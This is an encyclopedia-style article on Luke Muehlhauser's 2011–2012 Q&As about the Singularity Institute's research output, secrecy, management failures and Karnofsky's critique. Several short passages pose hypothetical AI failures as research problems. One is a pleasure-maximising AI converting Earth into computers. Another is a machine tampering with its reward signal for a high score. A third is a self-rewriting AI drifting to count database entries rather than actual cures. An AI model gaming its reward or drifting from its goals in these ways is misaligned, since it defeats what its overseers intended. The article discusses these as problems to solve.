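# Luke Muehlhauser's 2011–2012 Q&amp;As on the Singularity Institute's past problems

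## The institute, its new director and the questions he took

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small American charity devoted to the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived in spring 2011 as an unpaid visiting fellow, became its executive director on 7 November that year. Within hours he invited questions about the organisation on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. He answered nine in a video of 10 December 2011 (the first Q&A) and four in a written post of 12 January 2012 (the second Q&A). Many of the questions were sceptical, and some were blunt. He made his frankest admissions about SI's past management later, in a May 2012 reply to an outside critique.

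Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded SI in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, SI gave its purpose on early tax forms as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it spent two years on a programming language for this AI before cancelling the language in 2003. By August 2011 SI worded its purpose more cautiously. Its mission in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence, whoever created it, "benefits society".

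"Friendly AI" was SI's term for AI more capable than humans that acts in accord with human values. SI's reasoning was roughly as follows. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could also design AI. It might therefore improve itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next, until it was far beyond human ability. SI called this an intelligence explosion. Such a machine would soon find ways round any rules, so its goals would have to match what people actually want, but goals are hard to state. In a September 2011 interview that MIRI still hosts, Muehlhauser gave the example of a machine with the goal of maximising pleasure. It might convert most of the Earth's resources into computers, killing everyone, in order to run as many small digital minds as possible, each repeating the most pleasurable experience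 there is. That would be an existential catastrophe, and SI described its work as reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Only part of SI's effort went into the theory of Friendly AI. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jasen Murray and other SI staff to list everything they were doing. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Murray ran the fellows programme, which brought people in for a few months at a time. Michael Vassar, SI's president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that doing so is a skill. SI also put on the Singularity Summit, an annual conference with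 about 1,000 attendees, and supported LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started in 2009 to build a community that could think clearly about problems like Friendly AI.

All this cost about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year SI had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. These were rough figures from a conversation, but the one exact number SI sent afterwards, gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009, falls in the same range. By September, Muehlhauser told his interviewer, eight full-time staff cost $368,000 a year, and four of them were research fellows. Readers' questions about SI's research were therefore about the work of these four people. One was busy with popular books, and another, Muehlhauser, was about to stop being a researcher.

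### From visiting fellow to director

Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university but found he learned better alone. He wrote a blog, hosted a podcast of interviews with philosophers and scientists, and came to SI's attention through his popular LessWrong articles. He had assumed he was not special enough to apply for a fellowship, but Louie Helm, a former fellow, called him and talked him into it.

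He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011. Over the next few months he and Salamon organised a one-week rationality camp for about twenty people in a Berkeley house. He also taught at a longer camp, wrote a website on the intelligence explosion and led the drafting of the strategic plan. In August an appeal on LessWrong asked readers to help pay for a permanent post for him, and suggested that they write "Yay for Luke!" in the memo line of their cheques. The board hired him as a research fellow on 1 September, along with Helm as director of development. Two months later he was executive director, by his own count nine months after his first contact with the institute.

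Timelines lists Tyler Emerson as executive director from 2004 until early 2009, followed by Vassar as president. It lists no other executive director until Muehlhauser.

Michael Anissimov, who handled SI's media work, interviewed Muehlhauser in September, between his hiring and his promotion. Anissimov asked about thirty questions, mostly on decision theory, ethics and other fields that might bear on Friendly AI. The least comfortable question was why SI had produced no AI code. Muehlhauser replied that the open problems lay mostly in mathematics and philosophy. The questions in the Q&As came from outsiders rather than a colleague.

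### The call for questions

Muehlhauser presented the exercise as a step towards transparency and modelled it on a video Q&A that Yudkowsky had given two years earlier. He limited each comment to one question so that he could learn more from the votes about what readers wanted to know. Questions had to fit into a paragraph, and the thread stayed open for seven days. He wrote that he would "generally answer the top-voted questions" but skip some, and that he would favour questions about SI as an organisation over technical ones. He added that he might deal with others in the comments.

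The strongest objection was to the video. One reader begged Muehlhauser to use text, and complained that Yudkowsky's version had consisted of thirty separate clips with the questions on another page. Another found written English easier to follow than spoken, and had a poor connection at home. A third defended video and volunteered to transcribe Yudkowsky's old answers, then estimated that two hours of speech would take about twelve hours to type. Muehlhauser still used video, but *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, which he posted under his LessWrong username, lukeprog (2011), was a single recording with an audio file and a full transcript. He skipped the video in January. The copy of the January text on the institute's own site, MIRI's *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director*, uses the institute's 2013 name, although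 Bugmaster's question still refers to "the SIAI", the older abbreviation.

| Q&A | Asked by | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First | wedrifid | Is the turnover of staff and leaders a sign of instability? |
| First | JoshuaZ | Will it look bad that the director was recently an intern? |
| First | quartz | What will SI do about its perceived and actual lack of rigour? |
| First | XiXiDu | What could a mathematician as able as Terence Tao work on? |
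| First | XiXiDu | What would SI do with $10 million or $100 million? |
| First | JoshuaZ | Should SI work on rationality as well as AI? |
| First | JoshuaZ | What events would make SI rethink its purpose? |
| First | XiXiDu | Would SI do experimental AI research? |
| First | Wei Dai | Will SI do more research on routes to a good outcome other than building Friendly AI itself? |
| Second | Bugmaster | What does SI actually do? |
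| Second | XiXiDu | What would SI do if AGI were at most ten years away? |
| Second | MileyCyrus | What budget would Friendly AI require? |
| Second | Wix | How much do staff members' predictions of the singularity differ? |

Two people, XiXiDu and JoshuaZ, supplied seven of the thirteen questions. The questions came from a few persistent regulars who already knew SI well, so they are poor evidence of what the wider public thought of it.

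### Turnover and the intern

Muehlhauser answered wedrifid by going through the changes. Murray had resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. Muehlhauser, Helm and Shulman had joined the staff at around the same time, after each had volunteered a good deal. Vassar was launching a personalised-medicine company. He would stay on as president and keep making contacts for SI but, at his own suggestion, would no longer draw a salary. SI therefore needed someone to run it, and Muehlhauser was "the favorite choice for the job".

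On whether the departures were a cause for concern, he said that he was excited about the shape SI was taking but that it needed more people, since his own promotion had weakened the research team. He asked viewers to write to him. Each departure had an innocent explanation, but he gave no reason to expect fewer of them. In the comments, XiXiDu asked whether Vassar, as president of a charity trying to avert catastrophe, really thought his time was better spent on medicine. Another commenter, multifoliaterose, suggested that the company might earn money for SI and would test its members' methods of reasoning somewhere that gave real feedback. The arrangement was short-lived. According to Timelines, Vassar left SI in 2012 to found the company, MetaMed.

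JoshuaZ asked whether appointing a former intern raised "signaling/status issues", that is, whether it would look bad to people outside the institute. Muehlhauser replied "Not really." If anything was awkward, he thought, it was the speed of his rise. He called that speed one of the beauties of SI, where there was no need to "pay your dues" and the leadership put competent, committed people wherever they could do the most good. This may well have been a sound way to staff a small charity, but it didn't address how the appointment would look to outsiders.

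One of the longest arguments under the video was about Muehlhauser's habit of saying "at Singularity Institute" without "the". The commenter komponisto said this made SI sound like "a fly-by-night commercial outfit" and that this was serious for an organisation asking for donations. Readers voted Muehlhauser's first reply down to −22 and a later one up to 34.

### What he left out

The November thread drew more than thirty questions. Muehlhauser answered a few of them in the comments, including one about his reading habits, which he judged to have little to do with SI. He also turned down a request to publish the minutes of board meetings.

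Muehlhauser did not respond in either Q&A to the reader who asked what metric or heuristic SI used to measure its progress, and whether it could estimate when its work would be complete. He came closest in his January answer to Bugmaster, where he agreed that donors could not see a return on their money and listed forthcoming papers, a new website and an annual report. Donors could check that these outputs had appeared, but not whether they had made a catastrophe less likely. Probably nobody in the field could have measured that in 2012, and he could reasonably have said that SI had no such measure.

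The other large omission was about trust. A reader pointed out that if SI meant to build Friendly AI itself, donors had to judge its motives as well as its competence, and asked what it was doing to be "transparently trustworthy". The reader wanted structural measures, and ruled out in advance the argument that selfishness would be silly with so much at stake, because that argument depends on SI's own premises. In its strategic plan, SI did promise some structural measures, such as audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy. These guard against bad bookkeeping, but do much less to assure anyone that a small group with an extremely powerful machine would use it for everybody's benefit.

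Some readers asked similar but narrower questions. One asked how SI protected dangerous insights from espionage or carelessness. Another asked whether Muehlhauser had applied the optimizer's curse to SI itself. The curse is a statistical effect that arises when someone makes uncertain estimates of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, because errors in the option's favour helped it rank first. A charity whose appeal depends on an enormous estimated payoff is an obvious candidate for correcting this effect.

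### Wei Dai's question

In the comments, Wei Dai, a programmer who had published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure connections between computers, began by asking about recruitment. Yudkowsky had spent years writing about rationality, partly to find researchers, but SI had not gained a single full-time Friendly AI researcher from it. Wei Dai asked whether SI had expected that result. A commenter familiar with SI's plans replied that talented mathematicians and computer scientists were increasingly interested, and that with abundant funding SI could assemble a "pretty competent" team. The commenter distinguished this from a team with a large share of the world's best talent, such as the Manhattan Project, which had 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

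Dai then asked how good a team would have to be for its attempt to build Friendly AI to do more good than harm. The team might accidentally create an unfriendly AI while experimenting, or make a philosophical or programming error in what it believed was a Friendly AI. Its advances might leak, or its existence might start an arms race. Dai worried that SI, once it had money and people, would go ahead without properly weighing these risks, and doubted that even a world-class team would do more good than harm.

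The commenter answered that talent was perhaps the wrong variable, since abler people are more likely to bring about both good and bad outcomes. That hardly resolves the worry, because if a team learns to build a powerful AI before it learns to make one safe, there is a range of ability in which getting better makes the team more dangerous. Dai posted a chart of how the odds might vary with ability and invited others to redraw it. The commenter replied that people did try to estimate these risks and investigate alternatives. Dai asked whether anyone had posted SI's estimates. The commenter was concerned that a mixed outside audience could get in the way of accurate discussion.

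Dai's deeper doubt was whether SI could prove mathematically that a design was safe before anyone switched it on, as it hoped to do. Cryptographers have spent decades on a similar approach, in which they define "secure" formally and then prove that a scheme meets the definition. Such proofs still fail, sometimes because they contain a mistake and sometimes because the definition omits something an attacker can exploit. Dai expected proofs of Friendliness to be harder to get right, and thought there would not be decades to refine the technique.

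In the first Q&A, Muehlhauser answered a milder question from Dai, whether SI would expand its research on ways to a good outcome that did not involve building Friendly AI itself. He said it would, and that most of its existing work of this kind was unpublished because SI lacked people to write it up. But beneath the video, writing as lukeprog, he conceded part of the harder point. He wrote that many kinds of progress on an architecture that could hold Friendly goals would also be progress towards AGI that could take any goals, "almost all of which would be bad for humanity".

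Dai's comment on proof reached a larger audience in May 2012, when Karnofsky quoted it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to support his first objection and added that it understated the danger. Even if SI had built an AGI and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might fail to capture the values they intended, or capture them exactly and find that those values led to catastrophe. Even with the right values, the AGI might misunderstand the world, and the error might not become apparent until the AGI had already changed much of the world.

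## Was the institute producing research?

Muehlhauser collected questions in a November thread, *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. The two that drew the most votes were both about research. XiXiDu asked what SI would give an exceptional mathematician to do. A reader called quartz asked how Muehlhauser would deal with SI's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz wrote that almost no academics believed SI was doing high-quality research, which would hamper its plan to find recruits through professors and probably also meant that little of its research was high-quality.

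Quartz then cited Yudkowsky's recent statement at the Singularity Summit that building Friendly AI was mostly about understanding AGI rigorously, and much less about the specifically "Friendly" parts. If so, Quartz argued, ordinary researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work from SI, but they weren't doing so. Quartz added that the publications on SI's website were mostly "high-level arguments".

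When Muehlhauser asked what quartz meant by rigour, quartz described the kind of precise mathematics that a leading machine-learning conference or the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* would accept, with results clear and self-contained enough for other researchers to use. Quartz wanted there to be a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, alongside the standard works on causality, computation and information theory. That would not happen unless good enough research started soon.

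### Who rated the work

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he believed SI was doing high-quality research, and signed the comment with his title and doctorate. Another reader asked which research he had looked at closely enough to say so. Miller was writing a book on the singularity, the upheaval that many at SI expected from smarter-than-human AI. He had read most of what Yudkowsky had written, taught some of it at the end of his game theory classes, and admired Shulman's papers on AI arms races and on what evolution implies about how hard AI is to build.

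Shulman, who was on SI's staff, gave a fuller defence. He wrote that the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, considered SI's decision theory a major advance. Chalmers, Miller, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had all reported that SI's work helped their own. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue, had named Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as three inspirations for his dissertation, and had discussed Yudkowsky at the greatest length. Shulman granted that these people were a minority and that SI was not well integrated with academia.

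So some able people took SI's ideas seriously. But quartz had asked about researchers in AI and machine learning, and only Omohundro, of the five, was a computer scientist. Shulman also mentioned that Chalmers was frustrated with SI for not doing more to present its decision theory to academics who specialise in the subject. That supports quartz's complaint, since specialists can hardly judge work they haven't seen.

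Muehlhauser wrote in the same thread that the decision theory attracted people because they could see results. Vladimir Nesov, one of the people discussing the theory, replied that the results were "so tenuous" that their main role was to clarify what remained to be done. He thought this was a big step up from complete confusion, but that "the ratchet of science hasn't clicked yet".

### The case against journals

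Muehlhauser's answer in the video was mostly about academic journals, because that was how he had first understood quartz. SI's failure to publish in them had once been his own largest concern, lukeprog told viewers. In March 2011, before he joined, he had posted four reasons for publishing:

- Some donors would take SI more seriously.
- SI would look more credible in general.
- Short papers with good references would save its staff from answering the same questions again and again.
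- Papers in the usual academic style would help other able researchers to understand the problems, and perhaps to solve them.

Muehlhauser changed his mind after his move in April. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* gave four reasons in about as many sentences. When a reader asked whether he would argue against publishing as fully as he had argued for it, he replied there that he probably wouldn't take the time.

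He returned to the subject in the December video, again giving four reasons. More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the drafts Bostrom put on his own website, than read the journals. Much of the work on a paper is dozens of hours of "tweaking" after the author has written up the core ideas. Reviewers have biases and dislike anything that sounds weird. Publication takes four months to two years. Instead of the delay, the April list included the reason that SI could more easily influence established academics who already knew how to get published, as Shulman was doing. Muehlhauser said that an academic who wants tenure has to put up with all this, but SI wanted to solve hard problems quickly. It would still send a paper to a journal when the effort and delay were small.

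His main example was the Polymath Project, and he read out the account of it in Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted a difficult unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Nobody commented for seven hours. Then a mathematician in British Columbia suggested an easier variant, a high-school teacher in Arizona added a thought fifteen minutes later, and Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields Medalist like Gowers, joined in three minutes after that. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved both his problem and a harder one that contained it. Muehlhauser said that SI had already done the same thing, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had blogged about open problems in decision theory, readers had proposed solutions and improved on them, and the work had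 continued in a workshop and on a mailing list.

One difference that matters for quartz's question is that Gowers began with a problem stated so exactly that all the participants could tell an advance from a mistake and could agree when they had finished. If Nesov was right, the people discussing decision theory were still working out what their problem was. Nielsen also mentions that months of "cleanup work" remained after the 37 days, and Muehlhauser was proposing to cut back this part of research.

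A commenter called Dr_Manhattan pointed out that his list of reasons also left out peer review itself. Readers of the April post had already made the case for it. One wrote that a decent paper usually comes back from reviewers with a detailed list of criticisms, and is much better by the time it appears. Reviewers also stop authors from misdescribing rival theories or citing only the literature that suits them. Knowing that a paper has passed review helps readers who don't know the field judge how much weight to give it. Someone countered that Grigori Perelman had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal. Another reader replied that other mathematicians had since put the proof through refereed publication, and that the prize committee had waited for this before offering Perelman its award.

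Muehlhauser told Dr_Manhattan that SI did have outside associates review its papers. Dr_Manhattan suggested printing the reviewers' names on the papers, which would have taken almost no effort.

### Why there were so few working papers

Even if Muehlhauser was right about journals, their delays don't explain why SI had so few papers. The delay he complained of begins once a paper is finished and submitted, and in many fields the author can post it online the same day. Bostrom did this, and Muehlhauser had cited the popularity of Bostrom's drafts as a reason to avoid journals. A group that skipped journals to move faster should have had a long list of working papers on its website. Muehlhauser wanted most of SI's output to be blog posts and working papers, but in the same answer he estimated that SI had "something like 30-40 papers just waiting to be written". In January he put its output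 at "a few papers a year". At that rate, the backlog would have taken about ten years to clear.

Muehlhauser blamed a shortage of people who could write. He said the conceptual work was done and SI only needed researchers to write it up. He gave out his email address five times in the video. Soon afterwards, to encourage others, he posted a reply from a first-year mathematics student who hoped to work on the theory of Friendly AI.

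This explanation probably holds for surveys and arguments about strategy, where the ideas can be complete before anyone writes them down. It is much less convincing for mathematics, because mathematicians find out whether they have a proof by writing it out. An unwritten result of the kind quartz wanted may turn out to have no proof.

A reader called bryjnar thought the video had missed the point. SI said it was concentrating on hard technical and philosophical questions, so bryjnar asked, "where is the progress?" To outsiders, SI could look like a place where people talked endlessly about the problem without doing useful work on it. Bryjnar gave SI credit for Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory, which SI had published in late 2010. Muehlhauser described it as a step towards handling uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as a distant decimal digit of pi. But bryjnar wanted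 much more work of this sort, and thought the draft needed the tightening that a journal would have required. Bryjnar argued that until SI published credible evidence of rigorous progress, it would appear to lack rigour, and outsiders might reasonably suspect that it did.

"I couldn't agree more," Muehlhauser replied. He said he talked almost non-stop inside SI about the need to publish, and he named four papers he had written or was working on. Only one, a survey of open problems, "could constitute significant research progress". The others summarised what people at SI already thought. He was writing these first because nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly, and other researchers would need them before they could contribute. That was a sensible order of work, but it also meant that SI was still laying the groundwork for research eleven years after its founding. Yudkowsky had once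 argued that people who complained about SI's lack of PhDs would still have stayed away if it had hired some, but Muehlhauser thought the shortage of published research really did put many people off.

SI had other reasons besides lack of time for not writing for outsiders. In the November thread Wei Dai urged Muehlhauser to explain SI's strategic thinking in public, as Yudkowsky had eventually done with decision theory after first objecting that it would take too long to write up. Muehlhauser answered that he expected to learn more from an hour each with Bostrom and the researcher Paul Christiano than from four hours writing for "passersby". This seems at odds with his praise for a project in which a high-school teacher was one of the first to contribute. He also feared sounding crazy to people without the background. Salamon was franker, writing that her own similar excuses about time had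 been rationalisations. She had really wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she couldn't predict.

### Problems for Terence Tao

The exceptional mathematician in XiXiDu's question was Tao, offering to work full-time for nothing. In reply Muehlhauser read out five open problems from the September interview on MIRI's site:

- How can an agent make the best decisions when it can rewrite its own program, including the part that makes the decisions?
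- How can an AI keep the same goals when its basic picture of the world changes? Someone might define its goals in terms of one theory of matter, for example, and the AI might then discover a better theory in which those terms no longer refer to anything.
- How can an AI be made to care about the world outside it and not about its reward signal? A machine that only wants a high score can get one by tampering with whatever does the scoring.
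- How can researchers extend Solomonoff induction? This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. SI wanted a version that could use more powerful logics and allow for the fact that observers only ever see conditions in which observers can exist.
- How can a real computer approximate ideal methods like this one, which no computer can carry out exactly?

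Self-rewriting is a problem for ordinary decision theory, which describes an agent that lists its possible actions, estimates how well each would serve its goals and takes the best one. The theory treats the agent's way of choosing as fixed. If one of the possible actions is to replace the program that does the choosing, the agent can estimate how well this would turn out only by predicting what the new program will choose, including whether it will replace itself in turn, and so on through a chain of successors. It can't work out each of the new program's choices in advance, because the purpose of the replacement is to get a program that thinks better than it does. It therefore needs some general reason to trust that every successor will keep the original goals.

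If an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, a small early mistake could be permanent. A machine built to cure malaria might install a faster planner that accidentally counts cures recorded in a database rather than actual cures. It would then judge every later replacement by how well it filled the database, so it would have no reason to correct the error. SI wanted a "reflective decision theory" that covered such choices, so that designers could be confident that a Friendly AI would remain Friendly however often it rewrote itself. Muehlhauser said that traditional decision theories could not handle an agent that rewrites itself.

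Multifoliaterose, who was reluctant to donate to SI, found the list unsatisfactory, arguing that such problems were "way too vague" for even the best researchers to make progress on and that SI's staff had too little experience of technical research to realise this. In Multifoliaterose's view, if the staff did talk to good researchers, the main effect would be to convince them that Friendly AI was intractable. Muehlhauser agreed that a one-paragraph list in English was not enough, but denied that the problems were too vague. His example was the reward-signal problem, on which Daniel Dewey, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Bill Hibbard had all recently published papers. He agreed that the task was hard. He often said that Friendly AI might be impossible or even incoherent, and that solving many of the sub-problems would take something like Claude Shannon's invention of information theory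 "almost out of nothing".

The papers are good evidence against the claim that nobody could make progress, but weaker evidence about SI, since Dewey was the only one of the four whom Muehlhauser described as connected with it. At least one of the other problems was unclear to interested readers. A commenter under the video could not see why Solomonoff induction needed a more powerful logic, since it already considers everything a computer can compute, and had to guess that SI was worried about a universe that no computer could simulate. Muehlhauser said in the video that SI would like to explain the problems "in all their technical detail" before anyone solved them, but that it lacked the researchers and money to do so. Tao would therefore have had to start by helping SI state the problems.

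### Experiments and invisible work

XiXiDu also asked whether SI would do experimental AI research. Muehlhauser said experiments would divert SI from more important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. He said SI would run experiments, or pay someone else to, if they became more important and it had the money.

This was consistent with SI's view of the problem, but it removed another way for outsiders to check the work. XiXiDu had quoted a suggestion from Karnofsky, who would explain in May 2012 why he and his colleagues did not plan to recommend SI to donors. Karnofsky argued that if SI had unique insights into AGI, it should be able to produce innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, which would bring in money and prestige and give SI a demanding test to hold itself to. Muehlhauser did not address this argument in either Q&A. A fair reply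 is that a theory of which goals are safe to give a machine need not make the machine better at translation. But quartz had already quoted Yudkowsky as saying that most of the knowledge required was about AGI in general, and an insight of that kind might well have had other uses.

In a question for the second Q&A, Bugmaster said that SI did not submit its work to peers in the field and was not developing any applications. Bugmaster added that SI was either doing no AGI research or keeping it so secret that nobody knew about it, and asked what SI was working on "other than growing the SIAI itself".

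Muehlhauser called this his own biggest concern in the answers that MIRI keeps on its site. He wrote that SI had done "so much invisible work lately" that supporters could not see what their money bought. They saw the Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and posts, and a couple of rationality camps, which he called "good, but not good enough!" His remedy was to choose projects that were both useful and visible, including a batch of publications for 2012.

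He said the researchers had done "a ton of work" that they had not yet written up, and gave three other examples of what donors were missing: Yudkowsky's books, a rationality curriculum that Yudkowsky and Salamon were developing, and Shulman's work with people who study how to give to charity effectively. None of these three was research on Friendly AI, though all may have been worth doing. Muehlhauser later gave a similar account in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion with Karnofsky, where he said that for most of its history MIRI had been busy with strategic research, community-building and rationality training. Bugmaster had been nearly right. In 2011 SI was mainly building a movement that might one day support a research programme, while its critics were judging it as a research institute.

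### Judging work that stays secret

When discussing quartz's textbook, Muehlhauser raised the possibility that some of the missing research might have existed but been too dangerous to publish. He said that if a scientist created an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, most of us would not want the recipe published, and that a book on Friendly AI should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI systems either.

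XiXiDu predicted that SI would regard most of its progress as too dangerous to release, so outsiders would never see much of it. XiXiDu cited as evidence Shulman's statement that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. Bryjnar noted that SI needed people to take it seriously in order to attract money and researchers, but secrecy prevented it from showing them the evidence that would persuade them. Outsiders could not distinguish a group with brilliant secret results from a group with none. Bryjnar added that perhaps any organisation that seriously tried to build Friendly AI would have to be secretive and put up with a bad reputation, in which case the answer to quartz was that SI could not fix the problem.

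Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to release. He wrote that "quite a lot of research" could be done in the open, and cited as evidence the public document on open problems that SI was preparing. Other commenters agreed. One of them, Manfred, thought philosophical work on how to represent human preferences in a machine looked especially safe to publish. Manfred's suggested rule of thumb was that SI could release anything that would help a Friendly project more than an unfriendly one.

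Dlthomas proposed the most practical solution: SI should be conspicuously rigorous in the areas it could discuss, so that people would have grounds to trust it in the areas it couldn't. This is roughly how outsiders come to trust anyone who does confidential work. But if most of the problem lay in understanding AGI, as Yudkowsky had told the Summit, the safest topics for SI to publish on were also some of the less central ones. Good open papers would still have shown that SI's researchers could do technical work to a professional standard, which was most of what quartz and bryjnar were asking for. However, because Muehlhauser accepted that so much of the work was safe to publish, he could no longer use secrecy to excuse SI's failure to write those papers.

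## What had gone wrong in management, money and openness

Muehlhauser began the December video with SI's first strategic plan as an example of its openness. He said he had spent over a hundred hours on it soon after he arrived, working with everyone in the organisation, and that the board had then ratified it. He had sounded more rueful in the November thread, where he wrote that he quickly learned why there wasn't more of this kind of thing: "transparency is a lot of work!"

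SI finished the plan in August 2011. Its first priority, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), was "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity". The plan also set out how to improve SI itself, partly by encouraging a new organisation to take over rationality training. In January 2012 Muehlhauser also promised a new website and an annual report. But none of the thirteen questions he chose for the two Q&As was about SI's accounts, although SI had lost more than $100,000 to theft in 2009.

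### The board minutes

The reader who wanted SI to publish its board minutes asked whether there was any reason not to. One of Muehlhauser's reasons was that decisions published without explanation would look arbitrary, so SI would have to either explain every one or put up with "waves of criticism". Wei Dai asked whether the board didn't already discuss its reasoning in meetings, or whether members agreed on decisions beforehand and used the meetings to formalise them. Either way, Dai thought SI should spend more time explaining its decisions, and should find a better way to do it if minutes were a bad one.

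The best argument against publishing minutes came from the comments. If board members know that outsiders will read the record, they will have the serious discussion informally beforehand, and the record becomes "a work of fiction". Regular reports on activities and finances avoid this problem, and SI did start publishing monthly progress reports.

Lack of time was a weaker excuse for secrecy. One critic, whose main complaint about SI was its secrecy, pointed out that some openness takes little effort, such as letting anyone watch online meetings. Another, commenting under the video, complained that SI kept finding reasons not to release statistics on its rationality camps. By this critic's account, when volunteers offered to do the work, SI said the data were private, and when someone suggested anonymizing the data, SI said that was also too much work.

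### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had doubted SI since at least June 2010, when GiveWell (2010) published his view that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion but that SI was not a strong opportunity for donors. His long critique of May 2012 began with three objections to SI's views on AI, including its neglect of "tool" AI that would only answer questions. He then asked whether SI was the kind of organisation to bet on. A reader reposted this part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that it would get its own discussion.

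GiveWell normally looked for charities that repeated something already known to work. SI was attempting something new, so Karnofsky thought he had to judge the people. He used only public information, and his reasons were these:

- **Weak arguments.** He had read a very large share of SI's public writing and never found a clear response to his three objections. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of SI's major goals, so this counted against its competence.
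- **Few impressive endorsements.** SI's supporters pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had seen neither endorse SI's specific views. From their talks at the Summit, he thought they disagreed with them.
- **Resistance to feedback.** SI had passed up chances to test itself by aiming for something objectively impressive. The strategic plan was an improvement, but it had no clear measures of success beyond basic goals like a new website and vague ones like more papers.
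- **Unproven rationality.** SI and its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on the subject, but compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play.
- **Activities that didn't match the goals.** Staff spent most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books.
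- **The theft.** SI had lost $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. In such a small organisation he considered this a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both.

The point about endorsements left out Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom SI's representatives had also named in the February 2011 interview (Open Philanthropy, 2011). Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to SI's ideas, found nobody, and become a donor. That is much closer to what Karnofsky was asking for, though Tallinn was an entrepreneur and not an AI researcher.

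The criticism of SI's rationality was the most fundamental, because it affected how SI would respond to all the other criticisms. Karnofsky thought that when SI failed to persuade people, it often concluded that they were less rational instead of sharpening or re-examining its arguments, which gave it little reason to improve. He also feared it would hire people who already agreed with it.

Muehlhauser replied in the comments that Karnofsky's objections were either "correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He then listed sixteen changes since September 2011, when SI hired him and Helm, and in a later comment sorted most of them by cost. In the table, "low" means he thought the change had cost very little, and "moderate" means he thought it had cost less than some of SI's past spending, such as renting flats in downtown Berkeley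 for visiting fellows.

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all past years combined | Moderate |
| No donor database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive one | Low |
| Staff did nearly all the work | Remote collaborators did most of it | Not given |
| No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff and the board's approval | Low |
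| Very little communication about SI's work | Monthly progress reports and three Q&As | Low |
| Very little direct management | Muehlhauser monitored all projects and met staff regularly | Moderate |
| Almost no tracking of what major projects cost | Detailed tracking, with a summary for the board | Low |
| No staff worklogs | Staff shared logs with Muehlhauser, and he shared his with staff and board | Low |
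| Poor bookkeeping; SI ignored its accountant's recommendations | Consultants advising; search for a bookkeeper under way | Moderate |
| Many staff barely knew each other | A dozen or so staff dinners | Low |
| No plain introduction to AI risk | *Facing the Singularity*, a website and podcast | Not given |
| A confusing website with outdated content | A new one, nearly complete | Moderate |
| Too little monitoring of funds to notice a large theft | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them | Low |
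| Papers exported straight from a word processor, sometimes without authors' names | A proper template and checked references | Moderate |
| No account of SI's decision theory in the usual academic form | A contract with the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write one | Moderate |
| No effort to use search engines or free Google advertising | Heavy use of the free advertising | Low |

Muehlhauser said that he was not claiming SI looked great, only that it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". One reader warned that a critic could take the list as boasting about not being completely incompetent. Muehlhauser was also responsible for the changes he listed, and several were still plans. Still, few directors would have published the column of past problems.

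### Why had nobody done it earlier?

Muehlhauser added in a follow-up comment that SI had already been improving before September 2011, though more slowly. He gave much of the credit to a colleague hired in December 2009, who had built a "real" board, started monthly board meetings and financial reports, and helped cancel programmes that achieved little for their cost. Yudkowsky replied that these improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than SI had in previous years.

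Muehlhauser answered, "Really? That's not obvious to me," and estimated the costs. He classed half of the sixteen changes as cheap. He had drafted the strategic plan, one of the most important changes, while an unpaid fellow.

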